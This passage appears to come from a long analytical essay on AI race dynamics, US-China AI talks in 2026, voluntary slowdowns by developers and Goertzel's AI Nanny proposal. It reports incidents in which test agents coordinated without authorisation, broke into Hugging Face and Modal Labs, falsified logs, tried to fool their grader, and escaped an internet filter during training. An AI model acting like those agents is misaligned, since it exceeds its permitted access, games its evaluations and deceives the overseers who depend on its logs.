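| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

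Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. Knowing both can be safer than knowing only their own when skill and enmity both matter little. For example, two teams with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5 run a 56% risk if they know only their own capability and a 42% risk if they know both. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Researchers are much less ignorant now that developers publish benchmark scores with every new model.

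This result counts against publishing everyone's progress without a binding agreement, because the teams in the model can't make agreements. It doesn't count against Plan A, which would have companies publish their research, if a binding agreement is in place. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and so to reach any agreement that needs it.

The teams would gain a lot from such a deal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to share extreme profits, which would make losing the race less bad. Its formula gives each of two teams with an enmity of 1 an average payoff of 0.5 if both take full precautions, but only 0.29 in the race with full knowledge.

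Real races also last long enough for the players to react to each other. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved in a similar race. They based their choices on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

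That last finding conflicts with Armstrong's model, in which a wide gap is reassuring because the weaker team gives up. If governments behave like the people in the experiment, a large American lead would make China less careful. I would not rely heavily on a laboratory game, where the stakes are far lower than extinction, but the finding fits how companies and states talk about catching up.

### Which game the states are playing

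Teams in these models can choose only how carefully to race, but governments can also choose not to race. An example with two states and invented values for the outcomes illustrates when that makes sense. Winning the race and keeping control of the AI is worth 100, losing to a rival who keeps control is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both hold back, each gets 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

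Suppose a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 54 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is worth little unless someone can enforce it.

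At a 50% risk of catastrophe, the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Only the danger of winning has changed. With these values, the game changes at a risk of 40%, where even a race A is certain to win is worth no more than a shared pause.

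A stag hunt still requires trust, but less of it as the danger grows. At a 50% risk, A should hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that B will. At a 70% risk, being 29% sure is enough. Better evidence of danger can therefore make up for some distrust, and good inspections can make up for some doubt about the danger.

#### When holding back alone makes sense

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has argued that a state or company may do best to hold back even if its rivals don't. She made this case in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) and in a 2023 article for *Time*, where she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints might reach it first, but might also break the ice under everybody. People may be tempted to sprint anyway because they think the next person would be less careful.

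Both tables assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which Armstrong's model gives good reason to doubt. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if one state races and 90% if both do. If B races, A now gets 6 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 50 by racing and 60 by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back whatever B does.

The argument is valid, but it holds only if joining the race adds a lot of danger. With these values, joining must cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than two-thirds. If A values losing at only 5 instead of 20, the cut must be more than nine-tenths. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it possible that the United States and China would each refuse to run a superintelligence while knowing that the other could secretly run one. The commenter added that this would require a much stronger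 belief in the danger than signing a verified deal would.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion to Grace's with a less demanding argument. They argue that racing has large downsides, that its rewards may be smaller than people think, and that one state's racing makes its rivals more likely to race. This last point matters even at a 10% risk. If B will copy whatever A does, A can't get the 90 for racing alone and has to choose between 60 if neither races and 54 if both do.

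The 2026 experiment partly supports them, since people responded to what their opponents had done. But copying works only if each side can see the other's actions, and a secret project gets a head start before anyone copies it. There are also more than two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If careful developers drop out, the least careful may win. For now, the cost of computing power keeps most of those programmes far from the lead.

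### What each government believes

American policy has mostly treated the race as a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes this partly to companies that benefited from it. Palantir and Scale AI promoted the idea of a technology race while winning large defence contracts, including one worth $249 million for Scale in 2022. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials feared that the first country to reach general AI would gain irreversible dominance.

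The AI developer Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese Communist Party would use it to entrench authoritarian rule. This is an example of what Armstrong calls enmity. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will accept a high risk of catastrophe to prevent it. Fear of a Chinese victory may be reasonable, but it makes the race more dangerous.

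China's leaders seem to see less to gain from winning an AI race. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Xi Jinping talks more about gaining advantages in AI than about winning a race, and general AI matters less to leading Chinese developers than to American ones. A state that expects less from winning should find it easier to hold back, but it may also see no need for a drastic treaty.

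Some evidence suggests that views of the danger are converging. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's. The stag hunt depends on both sides believing in the danger, and that belief would have to start with agreement among researchers, though this is still a long way from agreement among presidents.

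### Whether either side would accept Plan A

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives two reasons why the AI Futures Project thinks China would agree. China shares many of the United States' worries, including social disruption and a risk to human survival. It is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

An example in which the United States has an 80% chance of winning shows how much the second reason matters. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth about 76 to the United States and 32 to China, while a shared pause is still worth 60 to each. China should want the pause at any level of risk, but the United States should want it only if it estimates the risk at more than 29%.

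Critics doubt that China sees itself as losing the AI race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists areas where China leads, including batteries, electricity, and industrial and humanoid robots. With those strengths, China may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but answered that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want one.

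His answer works if both governments agree about who is ahead. If each is optimistic about its own chances, there may be no terms both would accept. Suppose the United States believes it has an 80% chance of winning and China believes it has a 50% chance. At a 10% risk, the United States would want at least 76 from a deal and China at least 54. Those add up to 130, but a shared pause is worth only 120 in total. At a 30% risk, they would want 59 and 42, which add up to 101, well below 120.

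Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, but Washington would refuse those concessions. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Zvi Mowshowitz collected similar objections from readers and agrees that terms acceptable to both sides will be hard to find, but he notes that many agreements looked impossible until the need became urgent enough.

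The critique also calls Plan A incomplete because it explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power but gives no procedure for settling disputes before that point. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be giving a rival the power to cripple the economy at will, a definite danger, in exchange for relief from a vague one. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, and that even improvising with full transparency would be better than the current situation. That is probably true, but governments would have to believe it before signing.

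Arms control is the usual precedent, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that leaders have a stronger motive for restraint with AI, because it could turn against its developers or help one person seize power. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, and no president could use them to become a dictator at home. He prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned operations together every day while spying on each other. But they had a common enemy that was already killing their people. Misaligned AI has not yet done comparable harm, which may be why he and his colleagues give Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance.

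### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could restrain each other without a deal. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence expects the rival either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI. Both outcomes threaten its survival, so it sabotages the project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Because every state expects this, none tries to build superintelligence. They believe the major powers are already in roughly this position and want them to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

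In the table with a 10% risk, a state that races alone gets 90 instead of 60. If sabotage would leave it with 20, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage passes 43%. Sabotage can therefore deter a state without being certain to work, but it must come in time and the state must expect it.

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because radar stations can detect missiles in flight. A critic of Plan A asks how well deterrence would have worked if the only warning had come from a panel of experts who disagreed with each other and concluded that someone might have launched. The critic was writing about Plan A's agreed destruction of compute, but the objection is stronger against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which doesn't depend on inspectors in every data centre, because an intelligence explosion could begin with a software change that isn't visible from outside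 the building.

A state might also sabotage a rival simply to stay ahead. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described how the United States could hold China back under what his team calls Plan B, with options from strict export controls to cyberattacks to missile strikes. China could not reliably tell whether an attack was meant to prevent superintelligence or to help the United States build it first. Such threats also give every state a reason to hide and better protect its projects, which makes later sabotage harder.

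Sabotage therefore looks like an unreliable way to gain time. It could delay a large, visible project, perhaps more than once, but each attack risks a war, and the attacker learns only afterwards whether the danger was real.

### The talks of September to November 2026

Before Xi visited Washington for a three-day summit in late September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The White House then announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence." The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"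 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Neither measure slows AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to others. The leader in the example above behaves this way if it thinks the risk is low. Trump's estimate of the lead is well above the six months that Kokotajlo gave in August.

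Most of what the incident channel needs in order to work is not yet in place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into another country's computers might qualify. Australia has already reported such a case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. VOA also cites a Reuters report that almost 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it.

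In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement named who would staff the channel or explained what would happen after an alert.

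Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the regional summit there, though he also said people had to watch it carefully.

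Bessent described the most specific result the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this had nothing to do with competition over AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would check. The rule would cover only the use of AI in war, so it would not restrict AI development.

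Many specialists wanted the talks between the US and China to stay modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended an exchange of technical practices that left out export controls, and the Carnegie Endowment called a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Modest talks could still change the two governments' incentives a little. If both learned of the same frightening incident through the talks, they would have the same evidence of danger, and the payoff tables suggest that shared evidence matters as much as trust.

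Meanwhile, competition over chips has intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. In *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, GZERO Media expects Congress to add further controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate honestly about AI safety unless it faces the greatest possible pressure on chips. Such pressure could make China want a deal more, as the AI Futures Project's reasoning implies. But if states behave like the people in the 2026 experiment, it could also make China take more risks to catch up.

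## Slowdowns by the developers themselves

In 2026, while the American and Chinese governments were still arranging talks, two leading AI companies slowed some of their own work, which neither had been willing to do three years earlier.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Indian Express names Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, did not sign. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI and ethics, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored how people were already misusing AI.

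No leading company paused. Musk announced a new competitor, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared. That July several companies made voluntary commitments on safety and security, but none of these commitments limited how fast a company could improve its models. OpenAI then joined Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in founding the Frontier Model Forum to share safety standards.

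In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would hold back a model it judged too risky until it had strong enough safeguards. But the company could rewrite the policy, and it has since done so. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early promise to define each level of risk and its warning signs before building models at the level below. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without the detailed definition of the fourth that it had promised. The company said a 2024 revision had replaced the old wording. According to a critic's list that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the third version of the policy drops the commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally if Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks.

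In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, and studying them for alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. He is probably right that researchers can learn much more from today's models. But the 2023 letter also asked laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Outside scrutiny is the first step of Amodei's plan, and the laboratories could have started on it three years sooner.

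### From proposals to pauses

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI so that society and alignment research could keep up. Its reason, given in *When AI builds itself*, was that AI able to design its own successor might arrive before most institutions were ready. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, found few specifics. The company mentioned missile treaties as a loose model but did not answer questions about how a slowdown or pause would work. It had also filed for a stock-market listing days earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports that the company's in-house institute planned to research the matter with others.

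An accident at OpenAI changed the debate in July. The company was testing how well its agents could hack, with their usual safety restrictions switched off. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to score higher on the test. Some agents looked for ways to fool the system that graded them, and some ran experiments that hurt their own chances but helped the group.

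The damage was small, but nobody had told the agents to attack these targets or work together, and the company that built them had failed to contain them. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI revealed the attack on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not commit its signatories to slowing anything down. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at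 Google DeepMind. OpenAI backed the letter as a company, but in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

#### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI announced the first actual slowdown on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. By the announcement, some of this training had resumed under tighter controls, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. Besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) explains that OpenAI's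 rules then require stronger safeguards before development can continue.

New safety monitoring, which should warn staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime.

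Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that Altman still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By mid-September, a limited group of users had access to Astra. Liu also reports suspicion on social media that laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a failed run. OpenAI had some motive, because its revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and some investors were disappointed. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and the attack on Hugging Face was real, but people will suspect the same of every pause that outsiders can't check.

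#### The September essay and the second pause

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that:

1. each leading company let independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help;
3. democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

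According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Anthropic's CEO within a day. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk endorsed the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to delay an intelligence explosion.

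Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of the plan. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this step is a promise to let others watch, and that every part of the plan that would slow AI depended on someone else.

Eight days later OpenAI had another escape. An agent in training was looking for information in a stored copy of the web and got irrelevant results. It found a gap in the filter that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming the repair and attacking its own defences again, and it permanently abandoned the model involved. Training restarted on 1 October without access to the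 live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside.

This is good evidence that a company can stop its most important work quickly. The pause was broad, had stated conditions for ending and led to a lasting change. But it lasted at most 11 days and was meant to repair a security failure, so it provides little evidence about whether a company would stop because its models were improving too fast.

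#### Anthropic's delay

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work was still behind in January. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also restricted the use of one model inside the company and paused the general release of new frontier models.

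Six weeks is short given how fast Anthropic was moving. METR had just estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year or so before. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and kept up that speed for the other 46, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old speed. Progress also did not stop completely, since researchers could keep improving methods with the models they had.

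### What pacing would limit

Amodei would let companies keep training better models, but at checkpoints they would have to give evidence that each model's alignment is good enough for its abilities. He also suggests limiting what goes into making a model, including the compute used to train it, the kinds of training run, and companies' own use of AI to improve AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The point about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and Amodei's case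 would depend on Anthropic being able to tell in time that it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how it would know.

The most specific proposal is a waiting period before a new model may help with research on future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own new models that advance the frontier, with an exception for safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

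A wait of this kind acts on the interval between AI generations, which Ord identified as a limit on the speed of the loop. The table shows how often new generations would arrive, compared with having no wait:

| Time between generations without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 67% | 32% | 24% |
| 1 week | 33% | 10% | 7% |

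Anthropic's 14-day wait for each new model makes little difference while a generation takes three months, but it would cut the pace by two-thirds if generations came every week. These are the largest possible effects, because they assume that nothing useful happens during the wait, when in practice the previous model would continue doing research. A company could also avoid the wait by improving one model gradually and never declaring a new one, so somebody has to decide what counts as new.

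Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that rules only big companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. The objection about competition is weaker against a waiting period, which costs little to follow and applies only to models that advance the frontier.

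### What outsiders can check

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees are embedded at Anthropic as evaluators, with desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer privileges. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

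Evaluators with this much access could probably check a waiting period, because company records would show when a model finished training and which research jobs used it. They could check a limit on training compute in much the same way. A promise to improve capabilities more slowly would be far harder to verify. Even with internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic had sped up, so a company could break a promise to go a fifth slower without anyone being able to prove it.

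The arrangement also depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators have not fully received the promised employee-like access, because even companies with nothing else to hide have trade secrets. Those secrets are often the methods that make AI improve faster, so evaluators are likely to have the least access to the work that matters most for limiting the pace.

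### Why companies don't slow down more

#### Commercial rivalry

In the race models described earlier, companies keep developing AI as long as their rivals do, and the autumn's releases are consistent with this. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay and another Google executive had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its pause in general releases. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Releases are an imperfect measure of restraint, because a model that appears in October may have started training before anyone called for a slowdown. But the calls did not stop companies from selling models they already had.

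Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A lot of money was also at stake. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and each new capability helps justify the price. Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November, were up about 8% early on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors showed no obvious objection to the delay.

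#### Antitrust law

A company can legally slow down on its own, but American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are unlikely to excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. Posts praising an essay look like weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies can cite the models they later released. The suit may still make executives more careful about discussing a real slowdown with each other.

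Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can hold safety talks. Altman says safety work need not wait for one, and OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Shared safety tests are probably legal already, but an agreement on dates or compute probably isn't. A law that set the limits would avoid this problem, because companies would be following a rule instead of making an agreement with each other.

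#### Followers and hidden models

A slowdown by the leading developers also helps their competitors, including those that publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models on sale. A six-week delay would use up half of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is four to eight times as long as the lead.

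The gap between the leading companies and their followers is somewhat larger than it looks, because the leaders have better models that they haven't released. Some followers also train on the answers of the leaders' models, a method called distillation, so a slowdown by the leaders would slow them too. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on distillation at industrial scale. Such a crackdown would help companies that slow down keep more of their lead.

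A company could stop releasing models while its research sped up, because companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Customers would notice that releases had stopped, but only people inside the company would know whether the research had slowed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems get fixed.

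Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. It also does not limit training, compute or the use of AI to improve AI. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that the accord leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. At the signing, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

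Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies in the accord have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the common standards they would audit against. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the December deadline is a better test of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company.

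Even full compliance would be weak evidence that companies can slow down voluntarily, because hiring an auditor hardly sets them back in the race. But if all six had auditors who knew their training plans, the companies would find it easier to believe each other's promises to slow down later.

### Preparing to pace without pacing yet

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached a similar view about government policy. Writing soon after the employees' letter, they took its warning seriously but did not call for an immediate slowdown, because AI might bring cures and cheap robotic labour and it was still unclear how much automation was speeding up research. They added that shortages of compute or data, or diminishing returns, might keep progress at its current rate.

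Fist and Khan also think the risks could grow quickly. Anthropic's Mythos model was a large jump in hacking ability, and automated research might bring jumps of that size every week or even every day. Defenders would then have no time to prepare for threats such as engineered viruses, where attack may be easier than defence. Monitoring might fall behind the models, and a company whose internal AI was far ahead of everyone else's could gain dangerous power. They therefore want the government to take "low-regret" steps now, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, so that it could control the pace of AI development if necessary.

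This position is sensible for anyone unsure how close automated research is, and the events of 2026 support its call for preparation. OpenAI could stop its own training quickly because it controlled the machines, but no company can yet confirm that a rival has stopped. The case for holding off on pacing itself depends more on when AI research will be automated. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, which would leave several years to prepare. The forecasters who revised their dates in November expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Alexander estimated that the monitoring technology alone would take one to two years, so on the 2027 forecast the government would have to start pacing before its tools were finished.

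## Using one limited AI to prevent more powerful ones

Treaties, laws and company pauses all depend on people continuing to enforce them. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed leaving enforcement to an AI somewhat more intelligent than people. It would watch the whole world and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology, giving humanity time to work out how to reach a good singularity.

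He chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He admitted that the idea irritated him and agreed with critics who called it odious, but he couldn't find a realistic alternative that was less so. His follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), presents the Nanny as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about. It also considers a version that would prevent the singularity permanently.

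### The design

Goertzel lists four properties of the system and seven goals for it. He explains only some of them, but it is fairly clear what the others are for:

| Feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Intelligence above the human level, within limits | To understand and outwit anyone building dangerous technology |
| Access to surveillance systems worldwide | To find secret projects |
| Control of huge numbers of robots, and links to factories, cars and buildings | To stop a project physically |
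| Explicit goals, with every action chosen to serve them | To make its behaviour predictable |
| Strong inhibition against changing its goals | To keep it from drifting |
| Strong inhibition against changing its intelligence quickly | To keep it from starting an intelligence explosion itself |
| Duty to prevent technologies that threaten its other goals | To block rival AIs and new weapons |
| Duty to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | To make a long wait bearable |
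| Strong inhibition against acts whose results a strong majority of people would oppose | To stand in for consent |
| Duty to consider suggestions that it has misread its goals | To let people correct mistakes |
| Duty to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | To make its rule temporary |

Goertzel calls this system mildly superhuman but says it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. An AI that far above humans would be a superintelligence by most definitions. The limit on its growth rules out only rapid change, and an AI that became 2% more capable each year would be more than 50 times as capable after 200 years.

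### Enforcement in place of agreement

Goertzel argues from five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. That advance lets people do more and more damage with less and less money and intelligence.
3. People are becoming less able to monitor it.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

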